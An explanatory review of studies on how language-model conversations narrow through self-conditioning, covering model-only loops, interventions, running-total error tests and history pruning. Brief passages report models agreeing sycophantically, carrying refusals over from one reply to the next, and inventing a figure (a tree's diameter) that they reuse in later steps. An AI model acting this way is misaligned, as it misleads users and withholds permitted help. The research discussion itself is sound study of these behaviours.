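In each round, the three copies wrote in random order. GPT-4o mini decided whether each message addressed the other two copies. If it did, those two each replied once. A round therefore usually contained three to nine messages, with an average of just under seven.

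Before writing, each copy received only the most recent rounds and older messages that the software retrieved from a database because they seemed relevant. Messages could be up to 200 tokens long, and the temperature was 0.9.

The researchers ran this three times with each of five models, for a total of 15 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 are recent models, while GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 are older. They divided each run into blocks of ten rounds, converted each block into one embedding, and tracked four quantities:

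- Cumulative vocabulary: the number of different words used since the run began.
- Distance from the start: one minus the cosine similarity between a block and the first block.
- Distance from the previous block: the same calculation for neighbouring blocks.
- Distance between runs: the average distance between blocks at the same point in separate runs of one model.

The last of these measures diversity across conversations, and the second and third measure movement within one.

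To check that the embedding distances matched differences in content, Kong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances. The correlations between distance and rated similarity were −0.86 and −0.72, so the distances reflect what the conversations were about.

### The conversations stop moving away from the start

The distance from the start is zero in the first block by definition. It rose quickly and then levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds it averaged 0.192 and rose by 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is indistinguishable from no change.

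Most of the movement came so early that the first 50 rounds gave a fair indication of where a run would end up. Kong and colleagues fitted the curve

D(t) = d · [1 − exp(−γ(t−1))]

to the distance from the first round over those 50 rounds, where d is the level at which the curve flattens and γ is how fast it gets there. They then used it to predict the average distance over rounds 951 to 1,000. The prediction was off by 0.060 on average.

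Kong and colleagues call this pattern semantic collapse. But a distance that rises and then stays level doesn't show that variety shrank, because a conversation could cover many different subjects that are all equally far from its opening.

There is a limit to how different those subjects could be. If the late blocks have an average similarity of s to the first block, their average similarity to each other must be at least s². Here s is 1 − 0.192, or 0.808, and s² is 0.65, so the late blocks can be no more than about 0.35 apart on average. That still allows much more variety than a distance of 0.192 suggests.

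Two further analyses measure breadth more directly. The first uses the Vendi Score, the effective number of different items in a collection. Kong and colleagues cut the text into 16-token fragments and repeatedly drew ten at random from each third of each run (early, middle and late). Divided by the number of fragments, the score fell from 0.716 in the early third to 0.696 in the late third. Ten early fragments were therefore as varied as about 7.2 completely different ones, and ten late fragments as varied as about 7.0. The drop is statistically significant but very small.

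The second analysis used a topic model instead of embeddings. The model grouped words that tend to occur together into 20 topics and estimated the mixture of topics in each block. The effective number of topics per block fell 31%, from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100. The largest topic's share rose from 71% to 84%, and the mixture changed less from one block to the next. Kong and colleagues repeated the analysis with six different numbers of topics and ten random starting points for each, and breadth fell in all 60 versions.

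The topic model provides the best evidence that these conversations narrowed. The range of topics within each block shrank, and the conversations also moved between topics more slowly. Without that slowing, a conversation might still have covered many topics by discussing them one at a time. The Vendi analysis may have missed most of this because it used short fragments, and two sentences on one topic can still have quite different meanings.

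The kind of text a model narrowed to varied between runs. When the researchers grouped each model's blocks by their embeddings, the groups matched individual runs better than early or late stages. Phi-4's blocks fell into two groups, and both sounded like an office assistant even though the setting was an infinite space without rules. One group was full of words such as "clarity", "context" and "guidance", and the other of words such as "feedback", "continuous" and "improvement".

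The models also did not become more like each other. A classifier trained on shorter runs identified with 97% accuracy which of the five models was speaking, and it was no less accurate late in the conversation. This is consistent with the debates, in which each model tended towards its own endings.

### The comparison with Reddit

Kong and colleagues sampled 2,000 threads from Reddit discussion forums to find out whether people also stay close to where a discussion begins. They compared each comment with the first comment in its thread, and each model message with the first message in its run. By the 92nd message, the average distance was 0.748 on Reddit and 0.458 among the models.

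These distances are larger than 0.192 because they compare single messages. An embedding of about 70 messages blends their individual differences, so two blocks look more alike than two messages do. The models also wrote longer messages than people did. After a statistical adjustment for length, the gap over all messages shrank from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

A second comparison matched topic and length. The researchers took six questions from the forum AskReddit, gave each to groups of three models, and kept 20,000 tokens of discussion from each source. They calculated distance from the start using 200-token windows, and breadth using sets of 20 short passages. The table gives the averages, with the effective number of passages calculated from the normalized Vendi Score.

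| Source | Distance from the start | Effective number of passages, out of 20 | Change in that number, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.507 | 11.2 | +0.5 |
| Average of four models | 0.367 | 5.0 | −0.3 |

The last column is the most relevant to narrowing. Human discussions became slightly broader, while model discussions became slightly narrower. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, but small compared with the gap throughout.

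Much of that constant gap may come from the way Reddit works. People on AskReddit often reply to the question itself rather than to the previous answer, so a thread sorted by time is partly a collection of separate first answers from people with different lives. It resembles a sample across many conversations more than one long conversation. People also bring in news and personal events, which a closed loop can't supply.

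When Kong and colleagues adjusted for the number of contributors, the difference between the model groups and the Reddit threads in distance from the start fell only from 0.140 to 0.126. But they had only six questions, and every model group had three members while the Reddit threads had more, so the adjustment depends on an assumed relationship between the number of contributors and variety. Three people talking to each other for hours would make a better comparison.

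### Thirteen attempts to keep the conversations varied

For most of the interventions, the researchers ran new conversations of 200 rounds, three for each model and condition. The table shows how the averages changed from the standard set-up. Where the researchers tested several models, the table gives the lowest and highest results.

| Change to the set-up | Models tested | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
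|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised to 2 | 4 | −0.145 to +0.007 | −0.340 to +0.019 |
| Limit of 1,500 tokens per message | 4 | −0.048 to +0.058 | −0.195 to −0.025 |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | 1 | −0.034 | −0.106 |
| Long-term memory removed | 1 | Decrease | −0.178 |
| More varied selection of memories | 4 | −0.071 to +0.033 | −0.193 to −0.034 |
| Prompt that demands new directions | 4 | +0.019 to +0.089 | −0.054 to 0.000 |
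| Prompt with three brainstorming roles | 4 | −0.112 to −0.024 | −0.215 to −0.062 |
| Three different models together | 1 group | −0.011 | −0.086 |
| Uncensored models | 2 | −0.038 to +0.012 | −0.106 to +0.098 |
| Sycophancy reduced | 1 | +0.022 | +0.010 |
| Training for diversity | 1 | +0.403 | +0.259 |
| One model alone | 4 | −0.071 to +0.049 | −0.278 to +0.218 |
| AutoGen, a different conversation framework | 4 | −0.008 to +0.200 | −0.123 to +0.049 |
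| Unrelated text inserted regularly | 1 | +0.052 | −0.017 |

At a sampling temperature of 2, the number of different words multiplied, but three of the four models stayed closer to their starting point than before. Many of the extra words were nonsense. One message from GPT-4o mini mixed Spanish, French, Hebrew and Chinese fragments in a single line. Since the opening messages were also partly nonsense, distance from the start is a poor measure of whether the ideas changed at this setting. At temperature 0, separate runs still differed. Kong and colleagues explain that each run gave the copies new names, and this small initial difference was enough to send the conversations in different directions.

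They also adapted a decoding method that makes a token less likely if it would bring the message closer in meaning to recent ones. The method increased vocabulary, but the average distance from the start was lower with it (0.110) than without it (0.144). It compares a message with at most six others from the previous three rounds, so the model could return without penalty to anything it had discussed before then.

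Removing GPT-4o mini's long-term memory didn't help, as it should have if retrieved memories kept pulling the conversation back to old subjects. The model used more words without it, but both measures of meaning fell. It still received the most recent rounds, so this was not a test of a model with no history. Choosing memories from a wider range of earlier rounds didn't help either.

One prompt instructed the models to treat their memories as a blacklist and to change at least three things each time, such as the subject, the setting or the format. Another assigned the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper", whose job was to stop the group from agreeing too soon. The roles lowered the distance from the start in all four models, significantly in two. But that prompt also gave the group a fixed subject, research brainstorming, and a conversation with a fixed subject will stay near its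 start even if it is full of new ideas.

Another prompt gave the three copies biographies of the economist Herbert Simon, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Deborah Mayo. This made separate runs more alike, because every run used the same three. Personas had the opposite effect in the product experiment by Deng and colleagues, where each session got a different persona.

**Participants.** Combining GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in one group didn't raise either measure, and neither did using groups of five. The researchers could run only 30 rounds with groups of ten. The test with a single model is more informative for ordinary chat. A model that read only its own output also levelled off, at about the same distance from its start as a group of three, so the levelling-off doesn't require models to influence each other. The single model also kept a small vocabulary,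 so in this case the lack of variety was visible in the words too.

Kong and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters during its conversations. At each step, the model wrote six candidate messages, and the training rewarded those that differed most from the previous two rounds, from what the other copies had just written, and from the first three rounds. The distance from the start rose by 0.403, and separate runs differed much more from one another.

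In the transcripts, one run repeated the word "next" in English and Chinese, joined to fragments of code, for line after line, and another repeated "mathematical". The runs differed only because each had settled on different nonsense. When the researchers measured distance starting from the second block, after the language had started to break down, the gain fell to 0.094 and was no longer significant.

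The reward had no term for quality, only a penalty for moving away from the original model. MINT, the training method for emotional support, rewarded both novelty and good replies, and its replies remained coherent. The Qwen training therefore shows only that this particular reward failed, and a reward that also required replies to make sense might have done better.

Conversations between models also had limited variety in two other systems, AutoGen and AgentSociety, though the AgentSociety runs lasted only 20 rounds. In the last test, the researchers inserted an unrelated passage into GPT-4o mini's prompts every 30 rounds. The conversation changed briefly, then returned to its earlier range.

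### How much three runs can show

Apart from the training that produced nonsense, no intervention significantly increased either measure after correction for the number of tests. This doesn't prove that none of them work. With only three runs per condition, the uncertainty in distance from the start was so large that an increase usually had to reach between 0.05 and 0.12 to be significant, while the distance itself was only 0.192 in the long runs.

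Testing each model separately can also hide an effect that all of them share. The prompt requiring new directions increased the distance from the start in all four models, though not significantly in any one. The average increase is 0.054, with an uncertainty of 0.019 from combining the four published standard errors. An average this large would be unlikely if the prompt had no effect. The same calculation for AutoGen gives an increase of 0.085, with an uncertainty of 0.027.

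These two results need repeating, because they stood out among many and standard errors from so few runs are often too small. But the first agrees with the experiments on product ideas, where asking explicitly for something different was among the most effective remedies. Here, the request apparently sent every run in a similar direction, since the distance between runs didn't rise.

The results for distance between runs have a different problem. In 32 of 73 comparisons, the intervention made separate runs significantly more alike. These interventions included longer messages, no memory, varied memories, personas and a single model instead of three, and it would be strange if so many unrelated changes had the same effect.

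More likely, the three standard runs of some models happened to differ unusually from each other, which would make almost any other condition look uniform. The researchers' check supports this. Using six runs of Phi-4, they estimated that an average based on only three runs has a standard error of 0.108. Yet the standard errors in their Phi-4 comparisons are mostly around 0.05, because the analysis treats the three pairs of runs as independent even though each run belongs to two of the pairs.

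### Rare words, copying heads and agreeable models

Kong and colleagues suggest that the models' output becomes less varied because they keep conditioning on what they have already written. Common patterns become more common in the history, so the models produce them more often, while rare ones disappear.

Their first piece of evidence is that rare words disappeared more often than common ones. They selected the most common and the rarest words from the first 40 rounds, each group making up 10% of the text. By the last block of a 200-round run, 92% of the common words were still in use, but only 17% of the rare ones were.

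Most of that gap would appear even if nothing had changed. A word that occurs once in 40 rounds occurs on average once every four blocks. If it keeps that rate, its chance of appearing in any particular block is 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22%, which is not far above the observed 17%. The models may have stopped using some rare words, but showing that requires a comparison with a source whose word frequencies stay constant.

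The second piece of evidence concerns induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Kong and colleagues ran transcripts of the conversations through Llama 3 8B and observed how its attention heads responded. They looked for places where a token had already appeared with several different continuations, one more frequent than the others.

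At these places, the four strongest induction heads gave 21% of their attention to earlier copies of the most frequent continuation and 13% to matched alternatives. The model's logit for the frequent continuation was on average 3.9 higher than for an alternative, making it about 50 times as likely. The frequent continuation ranked highest in 61% of 759 cases. The heads also focused more strongly on frequent continuations in later rounds, though the trend was modest (p = 0.038).

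These results show that copying heads are active in this kind of text, but not that they cause the narrowing. If a conversation becomes repetitive for any other reason, there is more to copy, and the same heads will become more active. To test whether the heads are the cause, the researchers would have to disable them and see whether the conversation stays broader. They also examined only one small model.

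A third analysis used gzip, a file-compression program that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones, so a block that repeats the history adds little to the file size. Given the preceding conversation, gzip compressed later blocks better than early ones. A run's own history also helped more than the history of another run by the same model, and this advantage grew in later blocks. Later messages therefore reused wording from their own conversation, which the model's general habits can't fully explain. This is the study's most convincing evidence of self-conditioning, although the advantage grew only slightly.

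Kong and colleagues also tested two training-based explanations. The first is sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily. They found a direction in Llama 3 8B's internal activity that corresponds to agreement and steered the model the opposite way. Its preference for answers that matched a user's stated views fell by 58%. As a side effect, when asked whether 2 + 2 = 4, the model began its answer with "No" before calling the sum a fact that isn't open to disagreement. Its conversations still levelled off as before, so strong agreeableness doesn't seem necessary for the effect, at least in this model.

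The second possible explanation, safety training, is unlikely because two uncensored models, Cydonia and Noromaid, also levelled off. But both are fine-tuned for role-play and creative writing, and the researchers compared them with unrelated standard models instead of with the versions that existed before that fine-tuning. Only a comparison with base models could test whether preference tuning in general contributes.

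Finally, Kong and colleagues offer an analogy from information theory. In a closed chain where each state depends only on the one before, information about the first state can never increase. The analogy fits poorly in one respect, because a chain that loses information about its first state has no reason to stay close to it, and these conversations did stay close to their beginnings. Sampling also adds randomness at every token, so a closed loop doesn't have to lose variety just because nothing enters from outside.

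### How vocabulary can grow and shrink at once

In the debates that Ko and Geiping studied, vocabulary shrank, while Kong and colleagues report that vocabulary kept growing. The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measures. Ko and Geiping calculated the word entropy of each turn. Kong and colleagues counted all the different words used since the beginning, a total that cannot fall even when the entropy of individual turns does.

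Suppose the first reply in a conversation uses 60 different words once each, the twentieth uses only 40, and every reply after the first includes one word that hasn't appeared before. By the twentieth reply, the cumulative vocabulary has grown from 60 words to 79, but the entropy of a reply has dropped from log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, to log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits.

In the long runs, the total number of different words kept rising even as the models introduced new ones far less often. They introduced 4.7 new words for every 100 they wrote in the first 200 rounds and 0.7 in the last 200, a drop of 85%.

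Some of that fall would happen in any growing text. Kong and colleagues therefore calculated how many new words would appear if words were drawn at random according to their frequencies in each complete run. For the last 200 rounds, random draws would produce 0.35 new words per 100, half the observed rate. They conclude that the models kept adding new words faster than chance would.

But the calculation underestimates the chance rate. Random draws can repeat a word that the run used only once, or miss it entirely. Near the end of a run, such words are expected to make their first appearance at only about 40% of the rate they would if the run's actual words were shuffled into random order. That could account for the whole difference. Shuffling would be a fairer test, and it might show no special growth in vocabulary.

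The gzip results show that later messages repeated more strings from earlier ones, just as consecutive turns in the debates shared more wording. Neither study gives good evidence that models find more varied ways to express a shrinking set of ideas.

The studies differ mainly in what they compare when they measure meaning. Ko and Geiping compared consecutive turns, which didn't generally become more similar. Kong and colleagues measured how far large blocks of messages moved from the first block. A debate can keep changing from turn to turn while a block of 70 messages, taken as a whole, resembles the block before it.

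### From an empty prompt to a chat

The size of the blocks also limits what these runs can show about ordinary conversations. The first block contains about 70 messages, so a 20-turn debate or a 50-message chat would end before the second measurement. If the models' replies narrowed over the first 20 messages, the block measures would not show it.

The empty prompt is another difference, because without a topic a model can draw only on its own tendencies and the conversation so far. The online essay *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* describes repetitive loops as the usual result when two models talk without instructions or any source of variety. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 discuss their own nature in increasingly ornate language about cosmic comedy and melting snowflakes.

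A person in a chat supplies a subject, changes it, rejects answers and reports what has happened since. The study's closest test of this was inserting unrelated text every 30 rounds, but the software added that text only to the current prompt, without saving it to memory, and the models had no reason to use it. When a user says a knee injury is back, that message stays in the history and their running plan has to change.

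## Changing or removing the model's own earlier replies

Because the model retains nothing between messages, a developer can delete, shorten or rewrite its earlier replies before sending the next request. A user's message about a knee injury has to stay in the history, or the model will keep planning long runs, but the model's own replies may matter less. Changing only those replies isolates the effect of self-conditioning and can also be a remedy for it. However, most of these experiments have measured mistakes or quality instead of variety.

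### Planting mistakes in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the user names one word, and the model adds the word's number to a running total and replies with the result. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct replies are 12 and then 7.

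All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models also became less accurate at each turn as the conversation went on. The researchers measured this by checking whether the model had added each new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. They needed this check because a small, constant error rate would also eventually lead to a mistake in most runs. A model that is right 99% of the time at every turn has only about an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake (0.99^69 is about 0.5).

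Accuracy could drop because the history gets longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier totals with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no mistakes, a drop since turn 1 must come from its length. Raising the share of mistakes changes the history's content but keeps its length about the same.

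Both causes lowered accuracy. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further with each increase in the share of planted mistakes. Length affected larger models less. Three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the biggest Qwen3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted mistakes still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the text contains, which here is a series of unreliable replies. This explanation fits Yan and colleagues' finding that larger models copy repeated words more strongly.

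By contrast, when Qwen3 reasoning models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier total was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue a text plausibly. Another is that the software removes old reasoning from the history, so the model works out each turn afresh. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. An ordinary model asked to reason step by step still became less accurate as the planted mistakes increased.

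The researchers also tried two remedies. Telling models to check the previous total first helped the Gemma 3 models for a while, but the extra text used up their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Keeping only the most recent turns in the history worked better, and accuracy rose as they kept fewer turns. This works because the model needs only the latest total. But in the fitness chat, if the history held only three replies, the model could propose the water bottle again at turn five.

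These results concern errors rather than variety, and a model that adds badly may give a different wrong number every time. But they do show that the content of earlier replies can affect later ones when the length of the history hardly changes. The effect may also occur in less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks, which included shopping and household tasks, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that it is often a matter of opinion whether a single step in such tasks is correct.

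### Refusals and false answers that persist

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) examined conversations without planted text. They asked a model a series of questions and recorded whether each reply showed a particular behaviour: refusal, a false answer, or sycophancy. They treated the results as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. For refusals, the two states are refusing and answering.

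The table shows three invented models. All of them refuse 75% of requests in the long run.

| Model | Chance of refusing after a refusal | Chance of refusing after an answer | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by its last reply | 75% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Tends to persist | 90% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Tends to switch | 70% | 90% | 0.8 |

The trace adds the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

trace = P( refuses | refused last time ) + P( answers | answered last time ).

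For the persistent model, the trace is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. A trace of 1 means the previous state makes no difference. The amount above 1, here 0.6, equals the gap between the two columns of probabilities (90% minus 30%).

Across three open models and six datasets, the average trace was 1.31. Refusals persisted most, with traces of 1.57 and 1.59 on two datasets. On the dataset with a trace of 1.57, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. False answers persisted least, with traces of 1.12 and 1.13. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested only for false answers and sycophancy, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40.

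The order of the questions probably explains much of this persistence. Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that neighbouring ones were similar, to imitate a coherent conversation. A model that refuses one question about explosives is likely to refuse the next one too, even in a separate chat. When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. They conclude that the persistence depends on a coherent topic, but shuffling would have the same effect if the model were simply responding to similar questions in similar ways.

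A further test on a small Llama model is more informative because it compared replies to the same question after different previous states. In this test, the two probabilities add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, with sums of 1.17 and 1.05 for the two refusal datasets. The earlier figures of 1.57 and 1.59 are averages over three models, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the previous reply has a small effect and that the similarity of the questions accounted for most of the rest.

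In the open models, Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between a model's average internal state when it shows a behaviour and its average state when it doesn't. Behaviours with larger angles persisted more (correlation 0.78), and the researchers describe the model as geometrically trapped. But when they shuffled the questions, persistence largely vanished while the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle can't be enough to make a behaviour persist.

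The trace measures how one behaviour persists, not how varied the replies are, but it could improve the emotional-support study. That study's reuse rate is only one of the two probabilities in the trace. If a model validates feelings in 96% of its replies, whatever it wrote before, its reuse rate for validation is 0.96 but its trace is 1. Adding the second probability would show whether validation persists from reply to reply or is equally common whatever the model wrote before.

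### Real chats with shortened histories

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models need their earlier replies. It used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges about programming, writing, business and other subjects. From the second exchange onwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three smaller models with 4 to 20 billion parameters answered each user message with the full history and with each of four shorter versions of it.

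GPT-5 then compared each pair of replies for quality and for staying on topic. The table shows how many of the four models did at least as well with a shorter history as with the full one. The researchers treated small differences as negligible.

| History before the latest message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
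| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries worked best and often beat the full history. They also reduced the median length of new replies by about 25%. In one conversation about training neural networks, a model with the full history wrote 11,153 characters, most of which answered the user's previous question again. With summaries, it wrote 3,754 characters and dealt with the new question.

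Short histories work partly because many messages don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as self-contained, such as a request to outline an unmade Wes Anderson film after a request about Christopher Nolan. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often follow by starting again from the original request. The remaining 33.1% referred back without such detail, such as "The second one is wrong," which a model can't understand without seeing its earlier list.

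The automatic judge agreed with one of the researchers on quality in 74 of 80 comparisons. A more important limitation is that the earlier replies in the main test came from the original chat logs, so the models were reading other models' words. When the researchers had each model continue from its own replies instead, the version with only the user's messages did better than in the main test. Two of the smaller models gave better replies without their earlier ones in that setup.

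The comparisons don't show whether shorter histories make a conversation more varied, because the judge only chose the better of two candidate replies to a single message. If a model gave the Anderson film the same plot as the Nolan film, the judge might detect the repetition, but it didn't score repetition separately. Even when a message can be understood without the history, the history can help the model avoid repeating itself. No conversation had more than ten exchanges, so the results don't cover what happens by turn 50.

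Huang and colleagues' five histories would make a good fork test for a brainstorming chat. Counting the new categories among the next ideas from each history would show whether a summary helps the model produce new kinds of ideas or only leads it to repeat earlier ones that the summary omits.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for the spread of an error, invented fact or habit of style from one of a model's replies to later ones. In one example, a user asked GPT-5.2 for a program that plots data with the UMAP method, and later asked it to use t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting from the first program that doesn't work with t-SNE. When its earlier replies were removed from the conversation, it wrote correct code.

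Style can carry over too. A user asked Qwen3-4B how to call one Python function inside another, and the model wrote a tutorial. When the user typed "Reflect on your response", it wrote much the same tutorial again. In another chat, the model planned a program for storing recipes, and its reasoning included about 30 items beginning with "Also". Two turns later, its reasoning about user reviews included more than 50 such items. When the researchers removed the model's earlier replies, the list disappeared and the reasoning became short and organised.

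The growing list resembles the experiments in which a single recurring word was enough to start self-reinforcement. But such cases were rare. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found pollution in 104 of them (14.3%). Six of those involved repeated reasoning patterns or style, and most of the others involved reused code, false facts or a failure to follow a new instruction.

Those six cases are weak evidence of how often style carries over, because the researchers instructed Haiku to flag only harmful or incorrect influence. If every reply in the fitness chat listed three features and ended with the same offer, Haiku would probably count that as normal continuity. The researchers read some of the flagged cases to confirm them, but they don't report how many cases Haiku missed.

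For each of the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, Huang and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies with random text of the same length, to rule out the length of the history as the cause. The text came from Wikipedia or, for reused code, from unrelated programs. GPT-5.2 answered again, and Haiku found no pollution in any of the 96 new replies. One of them contained an apology for the "unrelated garbage text" in GPT-5.2's earlier replies, so the model treated the inserted passages as its own.

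This is good evidence that length alone isn't responsible, but the experiment lacks a control in which GPT-5.2 answers again with its original history. Some of the flagged problems might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. The random text also lacked any mistakes from the original history that the model could have repeated.

A model's earlier replies can also cause errors in calculations. The researchers tested 103 mathematics problems whose details arrive over several messages, and accuracy partly recovered when they removed the model's earlier replies. In one problem, the user gave only the height of a tree, and Qwen3-4B invented a diameter of ten inches. It used that figure in every later step and reached $97.80 instead of the correct answer, $96.

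Reasoning evidently doesn't prevent pollution in ordinary chats, since GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B both reasoned before answering. The running total may be easier because a model can work out the answer from the user's messages alone. To revise a story or a program, it has to use what it wrote before and decide which parts to keep.

### A classifier for dropping earlier replies

Removing every reply harms some answers, so Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn. It uses the type of message, the position in the conversation, the lengths of the user's and the model's text, and embeddings of the latest message and the history. From these it estimates P, the probability that the judge would prefer an answer written with the full history. The rule for keeping the model's earlier replies is

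P − λ · (length of those replies / average length) ≥ τ,

where λ sets the cost of extra text and τ is the threshold. Suppose P is 0.55, λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.4. If the replies are twice the average length, the score is 0.35 and the system drops them. If they are half the average length, the score is 0.50 and it keeps them.

At one setting of this filter, GPT-5.2 kept more than 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens. At another, the four models used 38% to 49% fewer tokens, and 88% to 93% of the answers were at least as good as with the full history. Turns on which the filter kept everything presumably count as equal, which would raise that last figure.

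The classifier is weak. Its F1 score was 0.61, and none of its inputs had a statistically significant effect on its own. One input, the total number of exchanges in the conversation, isn't known until the conversation ends. The simpler rule of dropping earlier replies whenever a message is self-contained doesn't require estimating P, but a system still has to recognise such messages.

Because the classifier was trained on judgements of quality, it might remove a list of earlier ideas just when a user asks for a new idea. A version for brainstorming would need to be trained on how varied the ideas are across a whole session.

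### Pruning the prompts of simulated characters

Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, measured variety across conversations rather than within them. They chose 20 starting points from 290 conversations in a simulated community whose characters are all played by a language model, and had Llama 3 8B generate ten conversations from each. They then compared the ten versions by the similarity of their embeddings and by distinct-3, the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total number of three-word sequences.

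With the full prompt, the ten versions became more alike as the simulation went on, apparently in conversations later in the simulated day. Within a conversation, they grew more different over the first few messages and then stayed about equally different.

A character's prompt contained about 2,000 words, and about 1,300 of them were memories. The rest described the character, its surroundings, and its previous and current conversations. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the prompt.

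| Removed from the prompt | Similarity between versions | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.791 | 0.535 |
| Previous conversations | 0.802 | 0.538 |
| Memories | 0.736 | 0.636 |
| Everything except the instructions and current conversation | 0.511 | 0.800 |

Removing the memories made the versions more varied, and removing nearly everything had a much larger effect. Adding back only the memory that received the most attention from the model lowered distinct-3 from 0.800 to 0.595. The memories restrict variety between versions largely because all ten versions start with the same memories. Removing previous conversations, the part closest to a model's own earlier replies, made almost no difference.

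To control variety more finely, Chu and colleagues developed a procedure that prunes the prompt before each message:

1. The model writes three trial replies, and the software measures how much attention they pay to each memory or other item in the prompt.
2. It ranks the items from most to least attention.
3. Starting at the top, it removes items until they account for a chosen share, λ, of the total. An item that would exceed the limit stays.
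4. The model writes its message from the shortened prompt.

If five items have attention scores of 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 and λ is 0.6, the procedure removes the first two. It never removes the current conversation.

At a λ of 0.85, similarity fell only from 0.791 to 0.771, and distinct-3 rose from 0.535 to 0.594. The gain is small partly because attention shifts to the items that remain. Even at a λ of 0.6, total attention to removable items fell by just 19%. Asking the model for ten candidate messages and choosing one at random increased variety far more, with a similarity of 0.634 and a distinct-3 of 0.695. But the messages were about half as long, and GPT-4's coherence rating dropped from 4.1 to 3.5 out of 5, whereas pruning raised it to 4.5.

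Pruning makes characters less consistent, because a character can contradict a fact that the software has removed. For example, a character whose biography has been removed can't reliably answer a question about what it studies. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o mini's average score for inconsistency rose from 3.00 with the full prompt to 6.68 when λ was 1. The researchers added a check in which Llama 3 compared each message with the removed items and replaced it if the conflict score exceeded 6.67. Scores fell and most of the added variety remained. However, Llama 3's scoring is doubtful, since its average score for the full prompt was already 7.02, above the threshold for replacement.

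The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more relevant to narrowing. The share of conversations whose final message was a repetition rose from 11% with the full prompt to 39% with λ at 0.9, and distinct-3 fell from 0.668 to 0.599. With less information about the character, the model may have relied more on the conversation itself, including its own recent messages. However, embedding similarity between versions dropped slightly, which would suggest more variety. Conversations that each repeat a different line can look varied when compared with one another.

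The order of the prompt also affected repetition. When Chu and colleagues moved the current conversation to the beginning and the character description to the end, Llama 3's repetition rate rose from 7.9% to 66.5%, although the prompt contained the same information.

### Choosing what to remove

Some developers restart the conversation. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes a word-guessing game that uses small models running on a phone. Hints became repetitive after about three puzzles in a session with the smaller model, which has 600 million parameters, and after five to seven with the larger one. The game therefore began a new session every three puzzles, and later every five. These are informal observations from about 15 sessions, and Oliveira attributes the decline to the phone's limited memory for context, which wouldn't affect a large model so early.

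The table lists the main options for an ordinary chat.

| Change to the history | What the model keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| New chat | Nothing | The user's requirements and all earlier ideas |
| New chat with a list of earlier ideas | The ideas to avoid | The details, and requirements the user forgets to repeat |
| Summaries of replies | The user's messages and the gist of each reply | Exact wording, code and figures |
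| Recent exchanges only | The current thread | Early requirements and ideas |
| User's messages only | All requirements | Everything the model proposed |
| Selective removal | Whatever the filter or user considers relevant | Anything they misjudge |

A new chat removes the influence of early ideas, but it also removes the earlier answers that help a model avoid repeating itself. The model also starts again from the same probabilities, so a collapsed model may suggest the same water bottle first. Adding a list of earlier ideas to the new chat addresses this. In Oliveira's game, the model received a list of words it had already used, because without the list it often proposed a rejected word again.

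For brainstorming, replacing the model's earlier replies with a list of product names or one-sentence summaries seems the most promising compromise. The summary "A water bottle that tracks how much its owner drinks" is enough to prevent a repeat, and it omits the original reply's bold heading, three features and closing offer. It may still lead the model towards tracking because it keeps the central idea. A list of plain product names would reveal less of each idea, but "water bottle" might not stop the model from proposing a flask with the same sensor.

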